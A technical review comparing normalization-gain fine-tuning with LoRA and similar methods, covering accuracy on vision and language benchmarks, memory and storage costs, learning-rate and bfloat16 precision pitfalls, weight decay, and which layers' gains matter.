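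Chen and colleagues take the results as evidence that gain training preserves a model's ability to generalize. However, their results tables have no scores for LLaVA-Med before tuning, so the results could also mean that the gains-only model changed very little. All methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, at which a gain trained with an Adam-type optimizer would need roughly 5,000 steps in the same direction to move by 0.1. The length of the answers also suggests that little changed. Slake's reference answers are usually one or a few words, but the gains-only model's answers still averaged 28 tokens, compared with 17 after feed-forward training.

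The results for report writing are similar. Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-Med on one collection of chest X-ray reports and tested it on another. Gain training scored 12.9% on METEOR, which measures word overlap with doctors' reports, and feed-forward training scored 24.5%. LoRA and prefix-tuning were within 0.2 points of gain training. Gain training and attention-layer training have identical scores in every column, including average length, which would be unlikely for two separately tuned models. Either the table contains a copying error or neither method changed the reports.

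Norm training failed on MISS, a much smaller medical model with 361 million parameters. Chen and colleagues trained its image encoder in full but only the norms in its text encoder and decoder. Accuracy on Slake was 39.9%, compared with 82.0% for full fine-tuning and 62.3% with LoRA in the text encoder and decoder. The norm-tuned model never answered "yes" to a yes-or-no question. When they trained the decoder in full too and kept norm training only for the text encoder, accuracy rose to 78.6%.

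A low learning rate is a less likely explanation because MISS trained for 120 epochs, or more than 70,000 steps. MISS had been pretrained on only 38,800 image-text pairs, while LLaVA-Med had been trained on millions and could already answer medical questions. Perhaps MISS's frozen layers hadn't learned enough for training the norms alone to work.

### Learning new image categories from a few examples

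Image classification offers a cleaner test. In *Strong Baselines for Parameter-Efficient Few-Shot Fine-Tuning*, Basu, Hu and colleagues (2024) adapted vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet to thousands of small tasks, each with a few labelled images per class. In their main set-up, the model assigns an image to the class whose examples have the most similar features. This needs no new output layer, so their method, LN-TUNE, trains only the gains and biases of the normalization layers. The smaller model has about 18,600 of these, or 0.08% of its parameters.

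They ran 600 tasks from each of nine datasets, with 40 training steps per task. Here are the accuracies for a small transformer pretrained without labels:

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (MSCOCO) | 61.5 | 62.1 | 64.2 |
| Birds | 85.4 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Flowers | 94.2 | 94.8 | 96.9 |
| Fungi | 54.7 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| Textures | 86.9 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
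| Aircraft | 75.4 | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| Traffic signs | 87.3 | 88.1 | 91.2 |
| Quick drawings | 73.6 | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 78.7 | 80.8 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 77.5 | 79.1 | 79.1 |

Norm training beat LoRA on six of the nine datasets, and their means were equal. The paper lists LoRA's mean as 78.9, but LoRA's nine scores average 79.1. On transformers pretrained with labels, norm training did best of all the methods. It also had the highest scores on ORBIT, a benchmark in which the model learns to recognize people's belongings from noisy videos.

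Basu and colleagues recommend norm training for datasets similar to ImageNet. For more distant datasets, they recommend another of their methods, which scales individual attention scores. The table only partly supports this advice. They count traffic signs, quick drawings and Omniglot as distant, but norm training beats LoRA on both traffic signs and quick drawings. It trails LoRA most on photos of aircraft, which are not among the distant datasets.

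Full fine-tuning probably does worse here because a few images can't determine millions of weights. Norm training is much less able to fit accidental features of the examples. If this explanation is right, its advantage should shrink as the training set grows.

### The Fine-tuning Shift Ratio

Norm training on only a few examples can still go wrong if they don't represent the domain well. Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification*, tried to measure this problem and correct for it after training.

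They start from the idea that the norms change more when the new data are further from the pretraining data. They measure the change by adding up, over all norms, the length of the change in the gain vector and the length of the change in the bias vector. For the data they use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Their Fine-tuning Shift Ratio is

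FSR = distance(pretraining data, target training examples) / distance(pretraining data, whole target domain)

Suppose images differ only in average brightness, which is 100 in the pretraining data, 120 in the target domain and 130 in the few examples available for training. The distance from the pretraining data is 30 for the examples and 20 for the target domain, so the ratio is 1.5. The examples make the new domain look further away than it is, so the norms are likely to change too much. If the ratio is below 1, they are likely to change too little.

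The proposed correction multiplies the change in the gains by a number λ:

γ_new = γ_old + λ (γ_tuned − γ_old)

A λ below 1 undoes part of the change, and a λ above 1 extends it. If the gains changed in exact proportion to the distance, the right λ in the example would be 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The correction does not rescale the biases, because Tan and colleagues expect them to need fewer examples to settle and found them more sensitive to rescaling.

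The link between data distance and norm change is largely an assumption. The paper's proof assumes that the two are comparable in proportion, which is close to what it sets out to show. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not always hold. One also usually can't calculate the ratio, because the pretraining data are private or too large, so they suggest finding the best λ by trial and using it as a clue to the ratio.

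#### The toy experiment

To test the idea with known distributions, Tan and colleagues trained a tiny network with one LayerNorm on artificial data in which each class was a Gaussian cloud of points. They then moved and stretched the clouds to create a target domain, and fine-tuned only the LayerNorm on some of the new points. They tried 2, 4 and 8 classes, 11 sizes of each kind of shift, and 5 training-set sizes from 1 to 50 examples per class, for a total of 3 × 11 × 11 × 5 = 1,815 cases. In each case they tried 21 values of λ between 0 and 2 and kept the one with the highest accuracy.

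Rescaling improved accuracy in 1,326 cases, by 2.39 percentage points on average. In 290 cases, changing λ made no difference. The best λ was usually below 1 when the ratio was high and above 1 when it was low, as the theory predicts. With only one example per class, this relationship became unreliable.

The improvement figures are inflated because they come from the best of 21 values of λ, chosen using the test results. One of these values, λ = 1, leaves the model unchanged, so the best value can never do worse than no change. Choosing λ without seeing the test results would give a smaller improvement. The relationship between λ and the ratio is more informative than these figures.

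#### Real images

For real images, Tan and colleagues used DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in six styles. They divided it into graphics (clip art, infographics and quick drawings) and pictures (photos, paintings and sketches). They pretrained a vision transformer on one group without labels, then adapted it to the same group or the other. The table gives average accuracies over runs with 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% of the labelled data.

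| Pretrained on → adapted to | Full fine-tuning | Classifier only | Classifier and norms together | Tan and colleagues' method | The same with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics → graphics | 54.8 | 59.6 | 62.8 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Pictures → graphics | 48.3 | 59.8 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| Pictures → pictures | 50.3 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 61.7 |
| Graphics → pictures | 50.2 | 56.3 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 57.8 |

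Unlike most of the experiments so far, this one includes a run that trains only the new classifier, so the effect of training the norms can be measured separately. Training them adds about 3 points on graphics and 1 point or less on pictures, and the improvement is almost the same whether or not the model saw that group in pretraining. This is hard to reconcile with the view that norm training mainly bridges a gap between domains. The test isn't perfect, though, because the transformer started from weights trained on ImageNet, so photos were never wholly new to it.

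Full fine-tuning does badly on average because it fails with very little data. With 1% of the labels, it scores about 24%, while training the classifier and norms together scores 40% to 45%. With 50% of the labels, full fine-tuning beats this joint training in three of the four rows. This supports the explanation suggested above for the few-shot results.

The method in the fifth column alternates between training the classifier and training the norms, so each adapts to a fixed version of the other. It also enlarges the features before classification and applies a learned scaling factor, though these two additions helped only slightly in the paper's tests. The method helps a lot in the first row and little in the others. On CLIP it appears to help enormously, but the baselines there look faulty. For instance, the classifier-only run's accuracy drops from 92% to 50% when the labelled data double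 from 5% to 10%.

Tan and colleagues chose the best λ on the test set, and this choice adds 0.1 to 0.6 points in the table. A fixed λ of 1.2, which they recommend for most natural images, adds at most 0.3 points.

The best λ may still reflect how much a model needed to adapt. On SUN, a dataset of scenes, it was always 0.2 or 0.3 for DINOv2, a vision transformer whose pretraining data included SUN. For OpenCLIP, which Tan and colleagues treat as not having seen SUN, it was between 1.0 and 1.5. DINOv2 thus did slightly better with most of the change in its gains removed, as one might expect if it had little left to adapt to. But the best λ raised average accuracy by only about 0.1 points for either model, so its exact value is uncertain.

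For models pretrained on microscope images of tissue, the best λ on new tissue datasets tended to be lower than for general image models, and Tan and colleagues recommend values of at most 1. They suggest that tissue images vary less than natural ones. They also expect norm training to fall short when a task needs information that the pretrained model doesn't extract from its input, even if the training examples represent the new domain perfectly.

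## How does gain training compare with LoRA in cost, accuracy and ease of tuning?

Gain training needs somewhat less memory than LoRA and far less storage. In the broadest published comparison on a text model, it scored about 2 points lower than LoRA on average. It is also easier to get wrong, because learning rates, number formats and weight-decay settings that work for other methods can leave the gains almost unchanged or move them in the wrong direction.

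### Memory during training

Zhao and colleagues measured GPU memory for several ways of training their vision-language models on a single 80 GB card.

| Trained parts | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model and connector | over 80 GB | over 80 GB |
| Query and value matrices, connector, embeddings, output head | 57.0 GB | over 80 GB |
| LoRA, connector, embeddings, output head | 29.4 GB | 46.5 GB |
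| Gains, connector, embeddings, output head | 24.2 GB | 38.3 GB |
| Gains only | 18.9 GB | 31.7 GB |

Gain training used 36% less memory than LoRA at 7B and 32% less at 13B. The paper's headline figure of 17.6% is the memory saved by the broad variant relative to LoRA at 13B.

Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that parameter-efficient methods save memory on gradients and optimizer states. The model's weights and the intermediate values stored for the backward pass still take up memory.

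We can estimate from the table how much memory each trainable parameter needs. At 7B, training the connector, embeddings and output head along with the gains adds about 266 million trainable parameters and 5.3 GB, or 20 bytes per parameter. The 13B figures also give 20 bytes. A gradient, two running averages and a high-precision copy of the parameter, at 4 bytes each, would account for 16 of those bytes. At this rate, the gains of Llama-2-7B need only about 5 MB.

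The LoRA baseline uses more memory than LoRA normally does because it also trains the embeddings, output head and connector. These account for about half of the 10.5 GB gap between LoRA and gain training at 7B. If they were frozen, LoRA would need roughly 24 GB.

The LoRA rank may also be higher than the paper states. Zhao and colleagues give it as 32, but their percentages of trainable parameters fit rank 64 at both model sizes, which gives LoRA about 160 million trainable parameters at 7B and 250 million at 13B. At rank 32, the broad variant would train about 27% fewer parameters than LoRA at 13B, instead of the reported 41.9%.

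With a smaller LoRA, the memory advantage of gain training nearly disappears. *PEFT-Bench* compared norm tuning with rank-16 LoRA on three matrices per block of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It converts peak memory M, in gigabytes, into a factor 1/(1 + M/94). Both methods got 0.77, so each used 27 to 29 GB. *PEFT-Bench* reports that norm tuning used less memory than LoRA, but any difference was too small to show in the rounded factor.

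Most of the remaining memory holds frozen weights. At two bytes per number, Llama-2-7B and the image encoder take up about 14 of the 18.9 GB. Zhao and colleagues say they trained in TensorFloat32, which stores numbers in four bytes, but the language model alone would then take up 27 GB, so the memory test probably used a 16-bit format. Storing the frozen matrices in 4 bits would save far more memory than replacing a small LoRA with gain training.

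Gain training isn't much faster than LoRA either. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning does three multiplications of about the same size: one in the forward pass, one to send the error signal back to earlier layers and one to compute the gradient of the weights. Gain training and LoRA both skip only the last one, so they save about a third of this work. If the training software discards intermediate values and recomputes them to save memory, the forward multiplication happens twice and the saving falls to a quarter.

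### Storage and serving many tasks

The difference in storage is much larger. These are the sizes for Llama-2-7B at two bytes per number:

| What each task needs | Numbers stored | One task | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 266,240 | 0.5 MB | 53 MB |
| LoRA, rank 1, queries and values | 524,288 | 1 MB | 105 MB |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices in the blocks | 40 million | 80 MB | 8 GB |
| Complete model | 6.7 billion | 13.5 GB | 1.35 TB |

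The smallest LoRA in the table is only about twice the size of the gains. For a user with a few tasks, even 80 MB per task is rarely a problem. Size matters more for a service that might keep thousands of customized models in GPU memory at once.

Such a service can also process requests for different tasks in one batch. All the requests share the frozen matrices, and the server multiplies each request's normalized vectors by the gains for its task. LoRA can also handle mixed batches, but it takes more computation because it adds two thin matrix products per adapted layer. Merging the LoRA update into the weights removes this extra computation, but the merged model then serves only one task. Folding new gains into the weights has the same drawback and doesn't make the model faster, since it has to multiply by a gain vector anyway.

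LoRA has much better software support. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) found that, of 20,834 sampled model descriptions that mention exactly one light fine-tuning method, 98.4% mention LoRA. It also says that LoRA is the only light format that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, can load. Hugging Face's library can now convert some other formats to LoRA, but converting a gain update would usually lose part of it, because the update can have a rank in the thousands and LoRA updates are low-rank.

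For a single task, one can get around this by overwriting the gain vectors already in a Llama model file with the new ones and loading the result as an ordinary model. This works in any program that supports Llama, but each task then needs its own complete model in memory.

Software support may also affect the choice of method. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, not every method works with compressed models, with several adapters at once or with merging.

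### Accuracy on 27 language datasets

*PEFT-Bench* is the most useful direct comparison because it tests norm tuning on a fairly modern text model and doesn't train embeddings or an output head alongside the gains. It fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each dataset. The model answered classification questions by writing the label's name, so it needed no new output layer.

Norm tuning trained the 266,240 RMSNorm gains in Llama 3. LoRA trained 14.7 million parameters, 55 times as many. BitFit trained 163,840 biases, which had to be added to the query and value layers because Llama has none. (IA)³ trained 196,608 scale values.

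The table shows unweighted means of the published scores in each group. The datasets use different measures, mostly F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Datasets | Before training | LoRA | Gains | BitFit | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (8) | 65.8 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 89.6 |
| SuperGLUE (7) | 61.3 | 82.9 | 79.0 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| Other questions and reasoning (6) | 53.9 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 81.1 |
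| Maths (3) | 54.2 | 68.8 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| Code (3) | 28.5 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| All 27 | 56.6 | 77.9 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 74.7 |

LoRA beat gain training on 24 of the 27 datasets, usually by a few points or less. Gain training won narrowly on two GLUE datasets and by 2.7 points on MMLU. It had the best mean score of the three methods that train very few parameters, though they differed only slightly.

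The paper reports average scores of 80.1 for LoRA, 77.8 for gain training and 74.7 for (IA)³. The LoRA and gain training averages match their scores on individual datasets only without APPS, a difficult programming dataset, but the (IA)³ average includes it. When both averages cover the same datasets, gain training leads (IA)³ by about 0.9 points, not the reported 3.1. LoRA leads gain training by 2.3 points with or without APPS.

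*PEFT-Bench* also combines accuracy, parameter count, memory and inference speed into one score. Gain training scores 60.19, BitFit 60.10 and LoRA 60.08. These differences are too small to mean much, and BitFit would come first if every average included APPS.

The large improvement over the untrained model partly reflects answer format. Before training, Llama scored 0.5 on a test of whether two questions are duplicates and 9.6 on WinoGrande, a two-choice reasoning test. Random guessing would score much higher, so Llama must often have failed to give a label in the expected form. Gain training raised these scores to 87.1 and 81.9. It clearly taught the model to produce the right labels, but the scores don't show how much else the model learned.

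Gain training often lowered scores on tasks that require longer answers. The score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 79.2 to 68.3, and all three code scores also fell. LoRA lowered the GSM8K score too, to 69.1, so the problem isn't specific to gain training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already solve many of these problems, and training on the datasets' reference solutions may have replaced its approach with a worse one.

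The instruction-tuning experiments by He don't include norm tuning. The closest method they test is BitFit, which scored about 6 points below LoRA on unseen tasks. The gap is wider than in *PEFT-Bench*, perhaps because learning to follow new kinds of instruction is harder than learning one task with a fixed set of labels.

### Other very small methods

The reinforcement-learning experiment by Yin and colleagues also tested two other methods that train very few parameters, rank-1 LoRA and VeRA. Norm-only training scored 41.8 overall, compared with 40.7 for VeRA and 40.5 for rank-1 LoRA, the same score as the untrained model. The unweighted mean of the six accuracies was 36.1 for norm-only training, 34.9 for VeRA and 34.5 for rank-1 LoRA.

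Rank-1 LoRA should train about 0.048% of the parameters, a thirty-second of the 1.55% that the paper lists for rank-32 LoRA, so the paper's figure of 0.0015% must be a mistake. Rank-1 LoRA thus trained more than ten times as many parameters as norm tuning and still did slightly worse. This is only weak evidence in favor of gain training, because the margins are small and all methods used the same low learning rate. But it does count against the idea that accuracy depends simply on the number of trained parameters.

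Hugging Face also runs a public comparison that covers dozens of methods. Hugging Face's *PEFT method comparison* trains models on MetaMathQA, a collection of worked maths problems, and tests them on GSM8K. The results that Hugging Face published in June 2026 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 don't include norm tuning, but they show how much accuracy and memory can vary:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Peak memory |
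|---|---|---|
| Lily | 54.9% | 25.6 GB |
| LoRA with rank-stabilized scaling | 53.2% | 22.6 GB |
| Ordinary LoRA | 48.1% | 22.5 GB |
| BEFT | 32.9% | 20.2 GB |

The post uses BEFT as its example of giving up accuracy to save memory. BEFT used 2.4 GB less memory than the better LoRA, but its accuracy was 20 percentage points lower. The model had not been instruction-tuned, so it had to learn both to reason through the problems and to write answers in the expected form. A test like this is probably much harder for gain training than most of *PEFT-Bench*.

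### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new training data don't cover. Hugging Face measures this forgetting by the change in a model's prediction loss on a sample of Wikipedia text, where lower values are better. No such measurement appears to have been published for gain training.

Changing a normalization gain affects how the model processes every kind of text, so gain training may not cause less forgetting than LoRA, even though it can change the model in fewer ways. Forgetting also depends on the size of the change. A model that has barely learned the new task will also have forgotten very little, so a low forgetting score is weak evidence for a method unless the compared models do equally well on that task.

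Both methods are easy to undo. A user who kept the original gains can put them back to restore the original model exactly, and removing an unmerged LoRA does the same.

### What a fair comparison needs

The learning rate is the most important setting to tune separately for each method. In one comparison of five rates, the best was 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, 0.0001 for LoRA at rank 512 and 0.0005 for BitFit, so any single rate would have been far from the best for at least one method. *PEFT-Bench* used 0.00005 for every method and acknowledges doing little tuning. Yin and colleagues used 0.00001. They also tried lower rates for LoRA, but those would have suited gains even less.

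The comparison also depends on how well LoRA is tuned. In the Hugging Face results, changing how LoRA scales its update raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, more than twice the average gap between LoRA and gain training in *PEFT-Bench*. Hugging Face also mentions a study in which LoRA matched supposedly better methods once its learning rate was tuned. People who propose a new method have an incentive to tune it more carefully than its competitors.

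A comparison of gain training and LoRA should use the same training data and, apart from the gains or LoRA matrices, the same trainable parts. Settings should be chosen using validation data that is separate from the final test data.

Gain training and LoRA are easy to compare at equal size, because rank-1 LoRA on only the query matrices of Llama-2-7B has 262,144 parameters, exactly as many as the gains in the model's blocks. A second comparison could give each method as many parameters as it needs to do well, since users usually care more about accuracy and memory than about the number of trained parameters. Both comparisons should use several random seeds.

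Despite its name, NormTune, a method from October 2026, is not gain training and doesn't belong in such a comparison.

### Choosing a learning rate

Zhao and colleagues warn that light methods, including norm tuning, are more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate than full fine-tuning is. Their appendix gives caption scores on Flickr30k for gains-only training at different rates:

| Model | Learning rate | Score |
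|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0006 | 37.4 |
| | 0.001 | 46.9 |
| | 0.002 | 44.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.000003 | 21.4 |
| | 0.00001 | 32.5 |
| | 0.00003 | 43.0 |
| | 0.00006 | 28.2 |

The paper's table has the two model names the other way round, which must be an error. The main results list 46.88 for the 7B model and 43.04 for the 13B model, matching the best scores in the two halves of the table above. The recommended ranges in the appendix text also fit this order.

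The 13B model's score fell by a third when the learning rate doubled from 0.00003 to 0.00006. The best rate for the 7B model was about 33 times as high as for the 13B model. Such a large difference is hard to explain between two models of the same family, and some of it may be chance because each rate was run only once. Three of the four rates listed for the 13B model, including the best one, are missing from the paper's list of 11 searched values. Neither recommended range is a reliable guide for training a different model.

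A rough calculation can at least rule out rates that are much too low. Since an Adam-type optimizer moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate η per step, a gain can move over N steps by about

N × η × (average of the schedule)

where the last factor is 1 for a constant rate and about 0.5 for a schedule that warms up briefly and then decays along a cosine curve. A gain will move this far only if its gradient keeps pointing in the same direction. To allow a change of 0.1 in 1,000 steps with a cosine schedule, the peak rate has to be at least 0.0002.

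This may explain part of the gap in *PEFT-Bench*. The gap was largest on CB, the smallest dataset, where gain training scored 67.6 and LoRA scored 83.9. CB has 250 training examples, and ten epochs in batches of four give only about 570 steps. At the paper's peak learning rate of 0.00005, a gain could move by about 0.014 in that time. On the five datasets with more than 90,000 training examples, where this limit on movement hardly matters, the two methods were within 0.3 points of each other on average.

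COPA is an exception to this pattern. It has 400 training examples, so a gain could move by only about 0.02, but gain training raised the score from 73.8 to 97.7, practically the same as LoRA's. Small changes to many gains can evidently be enough when the model can already do the task. Chance may also have contributed to the gap on CB, whose test set has only 56 examples.

### Rounding in bfloat16

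Even with a well-chosen learning rate, training can fail if rounding erases the updates. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values but has only two to three significant decimal digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0039 apart.

Suppose a gain is about 0.8 and the optimizer tries to raise it by 0.0001. The result lies much closer to the old value than to the next bfloat16 number, so it rounds back to the old value. The same thing happens at the next step, and the gain never moves, however many steps there are. An update has to exceed about half the distance between neighboring numbers to have any effect:

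| Size of gain | Distance between neighbors | Smallest update that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.00012 | 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00024 |
| 0.8 | 0.0039 | 0.002 |
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0.0078 |

LoRA largely avoids this problem at the start because its matrix B begins at zero, where bfloat16 numbers are very close together. The same training script could therefore work for LoRA but leave most of the gains unchanged in gain training. The training loss might still fall a little if the smallest gains moved, or if the script also trained an output layer.

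The remedy is to keep the trainable gains in 32-bit format, where neighboring values near 0.8 are about 0.00000006 apart. For Llama-2-7B, this takes only 1 MB. Many training programs keep a 32-bit copy automatically, but they may still round it to bfloat16 for the forward pass. Updates to a gain near 0.8 would then affect the model only after they added up to about 0.002, or 20 steps of 0.0001 in the same direction.

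Saving the trained gains in bfloat16 can also lose information. If a gain has changed by 0.01, rounding can introduce an error of up to 0.002, a fifth of the change. A 32-bit file avoids this and is still only 1 MB per task.

After training, it helps to count how many gains differ from their pretrained values in the number format the model will use. If hardly any do, a poor score is not evidence of what gain training can achieve.

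### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks each trained parameter slightly at every step. In AdamW, a common optimizer, the update for a gain is

γ ← γ − η · u − η · λ · γ

where u is the step that Adam computes from the gradients and λ is the strength of the decay. The last term pulls γ towards zero.

Pulling LoRA's parameters towards zero also pulls the model towards its pretrained state, because the adapted layer is the same as the original when the product BA is zero. In gain training, the pretrained model corresponds to the gain vector γ₀ rather than to zero, so a pull towards zero shrinks every coordinate, whether or not the new task requires it.

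The effect of weight decay depends on the learning rate and λ. With a peak rate of 0.001, a cosine schedule, 2,000 steps and λ = 0.1, decay alone would shrink a gain by about 10%. If this happened to all the gains before an attention layer, the attention scores would fall by about 18%. The gradient would oppose the decay wherever shrinking a gain hurt performance on the training data. Gains that matter only for other kinds of text would still shrink, so weight decay could cause forgetting.

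Weight decay has a negligible effect at the settings in *PEFT-Bench*, a learning rate of 0.00005 and λ = 0.00001. Zhao and colleagues set weight decay to zero.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-style models with 0.5 billion parameters from scratch, switching weight decay on or off separately for the input and output norms. Decay on the input norms improved the results, but decay on the output norms made them worse. The researchers also note that OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen differ in whether they apply decay to gains.

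The explanation for input norms doesn't carry over to gain training. In pretraining, the gain and the weights that follow it are both trainable, so one can grow while the other shrinks. If only the weights decay, the gains can keep growing, which makes training less stable. In gain training, the weights are frozen, so they can't shrink as the gains grow.

Wang and colleagues argue against weight decay on output norms because those gains affect what the model can compute, and shrinking them restricts the layer's output. When the weights are frozen, the same is true of input norms. The pretraining results therefore support turning weight decay off in gain training more than leaving it on.

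If regularization is useful, for example with very few training examples, we can write the gain as γ = γ₀ + δ, where γ₀ is the pretrained gain, start δ at zero and apply weight decay only to δ. Decay then pulls the model back towards its pretrained state, as it does for LoRA. Since δ starts at zero, 16-bit numbers can also represent its small updates, although the sum γ₀ + δ still needs higher precision.

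### Training LoRA and gains together

It costs almost nothing to add gain training to LoRA. Rank-32 LoRA on all the matrices in Llama-2-7B's blocks has about 80 million parameters, and the gains add 0.3% to that. For a matrix that follows a norm, the combined layer computes

(W diag(γ) + BA diag(γ)) n(x)

where γ, B and A are all trainable. One could expect the combination to help when a task needs both a broad rescaling and a few new directions.

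There is little evidence on whether combining gain training with LoRA helps. The BERT tests that combined methods didn't include LoRA, and LLaMA2-Accessory's recipe for training biases, norms and LoRA together has no benchmark score.

A useful experiment would compare LoRA alone, gains alone and both together. It would also include LoRA at a slightly higher rank, to check whether any improvement from the combination comes only from the extra parameters. The gains would need their own learning rate and weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.0001, which worked well for LoRA in He's experiments, gains can move by only about 0.05 in 1,000 steps with a cosine schedule, so a shared learning rate could make the combination look useless when the gains had hardly trained.

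## Which layers' gains matter most?

Researchers have used three tests to decide whether a gain matters: whether full fine-tuning changes it a lot, whether training it without the other gains is enough for a task, and whether altering it damages the model. A gain can pass one test and fail another, but papers on gain training often treat a positive result on one test as support for the others. Most of the detailed evidence comes from BERT, whose norms work differently from Llama's.

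### How far gains move in full fine-tuning

ValizadehAslani and Liang fully fine-tuned BERT-large on each GLUE task and measured how much each component changed. For a component with n parameters, they calculated the average absolute change:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ |fine-tuned valueᵢ − pretrained valueᵢ|

On most tasks, D was largest for the norm after the feed-forward layer, which is why they chose to train that norm alone.

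D does not account for a parameter's initial size. A gain of 0.8 that moves by 0.004 changes by 0.5%, while a matrix weight of 0.04 that moves by 0.001 changes by 2.5%. D is four times as large for the gain, even though the weight's percentage change is five times as large. Gains are usually much larger than individual matrix weights, so a ranking by percentage change could look quite different.

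ValizadehAslani and Liang also ranked the components by Fisher information. For a parameter ωᵢ and N training examples with inputs xⱼ and labels yⱼ, this is

F(ωᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ (∂ log p(yⱼ | xⱼ) / ∂ωᵢ)²

A high value means that a small change in the parameter strongly affects the probability of the correct label. The norm after the feed-forward layer had the highest average value across its parameters, followed by the norm after attention and then all six kinds of weight matrix.

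We'd expect a gain to have a high score per parameter, because each one affects thousands of weights at once. The score also depends on how we parameterize the model. In a pre-norm model, we could double a gain and halve the weights it multiplies without changing any output, but the gain's Fisher information would fall to a quarter of its old value.

Qi and colleagues used D to see which norms changed when they trained only the norms of BERT-large. Blocks 15 to 24 changed more than the earlier blocks, and the gains there changed more than the biases. Yet training only the biases gave better scores than training only the gains, so the parameters that changed most were not the most useful ones to train.

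How much the norms change also depends on how long training lasts. They changed most on SST-2 (67,349 examples), less on SICK (4,439) and least on CB (250). Qi and colleagues suggest that larger datasets contain more varied examples and so need larger changes. A simpler explanation is the number of optimizer steps. With their batch sizes and a limit of 30 epochs, the three runs could last about 7,900, 540 and 240 steps.

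### Why reinforcement learning seems to leave gains unchanged

Evidence from newer models at first appears to contradict the BERT result. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning or training on human preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

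Two of the models were examined component by component. One was trained on pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), and the other was trained on mathematics with a reinforcement-learning method called PRIME. In both, training changed a similar share of the parameters in nearly all the weight matrices, but almost none of those in the norms.

Low precision could explain most of this difference. All the models were stored in bfloat16, where a large parameter has to move further than a small one before its stored value changes. In their own DPO and PRIME runs, Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005, which is roughly how far a parameter moves per step:

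| Parameter | Change needed to alter the stored value | Steps in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix weight of 0.02 | 0.00006 | about 120 |
| Gain of 0.8 | 0.002 | about 3,900 |

The PRIME model trained for fewer than 400 steps, judging by the paper's comparison with a longer run. If its learning rate was the same, a gain could have moved by at most about 0.0002, even if every gradient pushed it in the same direction. The stored value of any gain above about 0.06 would then have stayed the same.

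The measurement also misses some changes in very small weights, because Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This doesn't explain the result for gains, since neighboring bfloat16 values near a typical gain differ by hundreds of times that amount.

Other work supports the role of precision. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of parameters had nonzero gradients at each step of reinforcement learning, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values didn't change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They argue that precision can't be the whole explanation, because the training software accumulates updates in 32-bit format and reinforcement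 learning repeatedly changes the same regions of the weight matrices. However, they analyzed those regions only in the matrices, not in the norms.

Mukherjee and colleagues provide stronger evidence that DPO and PRIME don't require training the gains. They repeated both runs and updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, which left nearly all the gains frozen. Average scores rose slightly, from 40.3 to 41.9 for DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 for PRIME. We can't tell from this what training the gains could achieve if the weight matrices were frozen instead.

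### Training only some of the norms

Qi and colleagues tested several subsets of BERT's normalization layers on their eight language-understanding datasets. Each subset in the table contains half of the gains and half of the biases.

| Norms trained | BERT-large | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0 | 74.9 |
| After feed-forward, in every block | 75.0 | 73.6 |
| After attention, in every block | 74.6 | 73.3 |
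| Both norms, first half of the blocks | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| Both norms, second half of the blocks | 73.4 | 69.2 |

Training one norm in every block worked better than training both norms in half the blocks, by 1 to 2 points on BERT-large and 3 to 4 on BERT-base. Small adjustments throughout the network therefore seem more useful than the same number in one part of it.

It's much less clear which norm in a block matters more. The paper's text ranks the norm after attention higher, but the averages are slightly better for the norm after the feed-forward layer. That difference, 0.3 or 0.4 points, is too small to settle the question, since the paper reports two averages for the same method that differ by almost a point.

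The evidence on depth is also weak. Qi and colleagues conclude that later blocks matter more in BERT-large and earlier ones in BERT-base. Most of the difference on BERT-base comes from one entity-recognition dataset, where the first half of the blocks scored 78.2 and the second half 71.3. Without that dataset, the average gap shrinks from 1.1 points to about 0.3.

Training all the gains and no biases also trains half of the normalization parameters, and on both models it had the lowest average of any half tested. No run trained only the gains of selected blocks, which would be the closest match to a Llama model.

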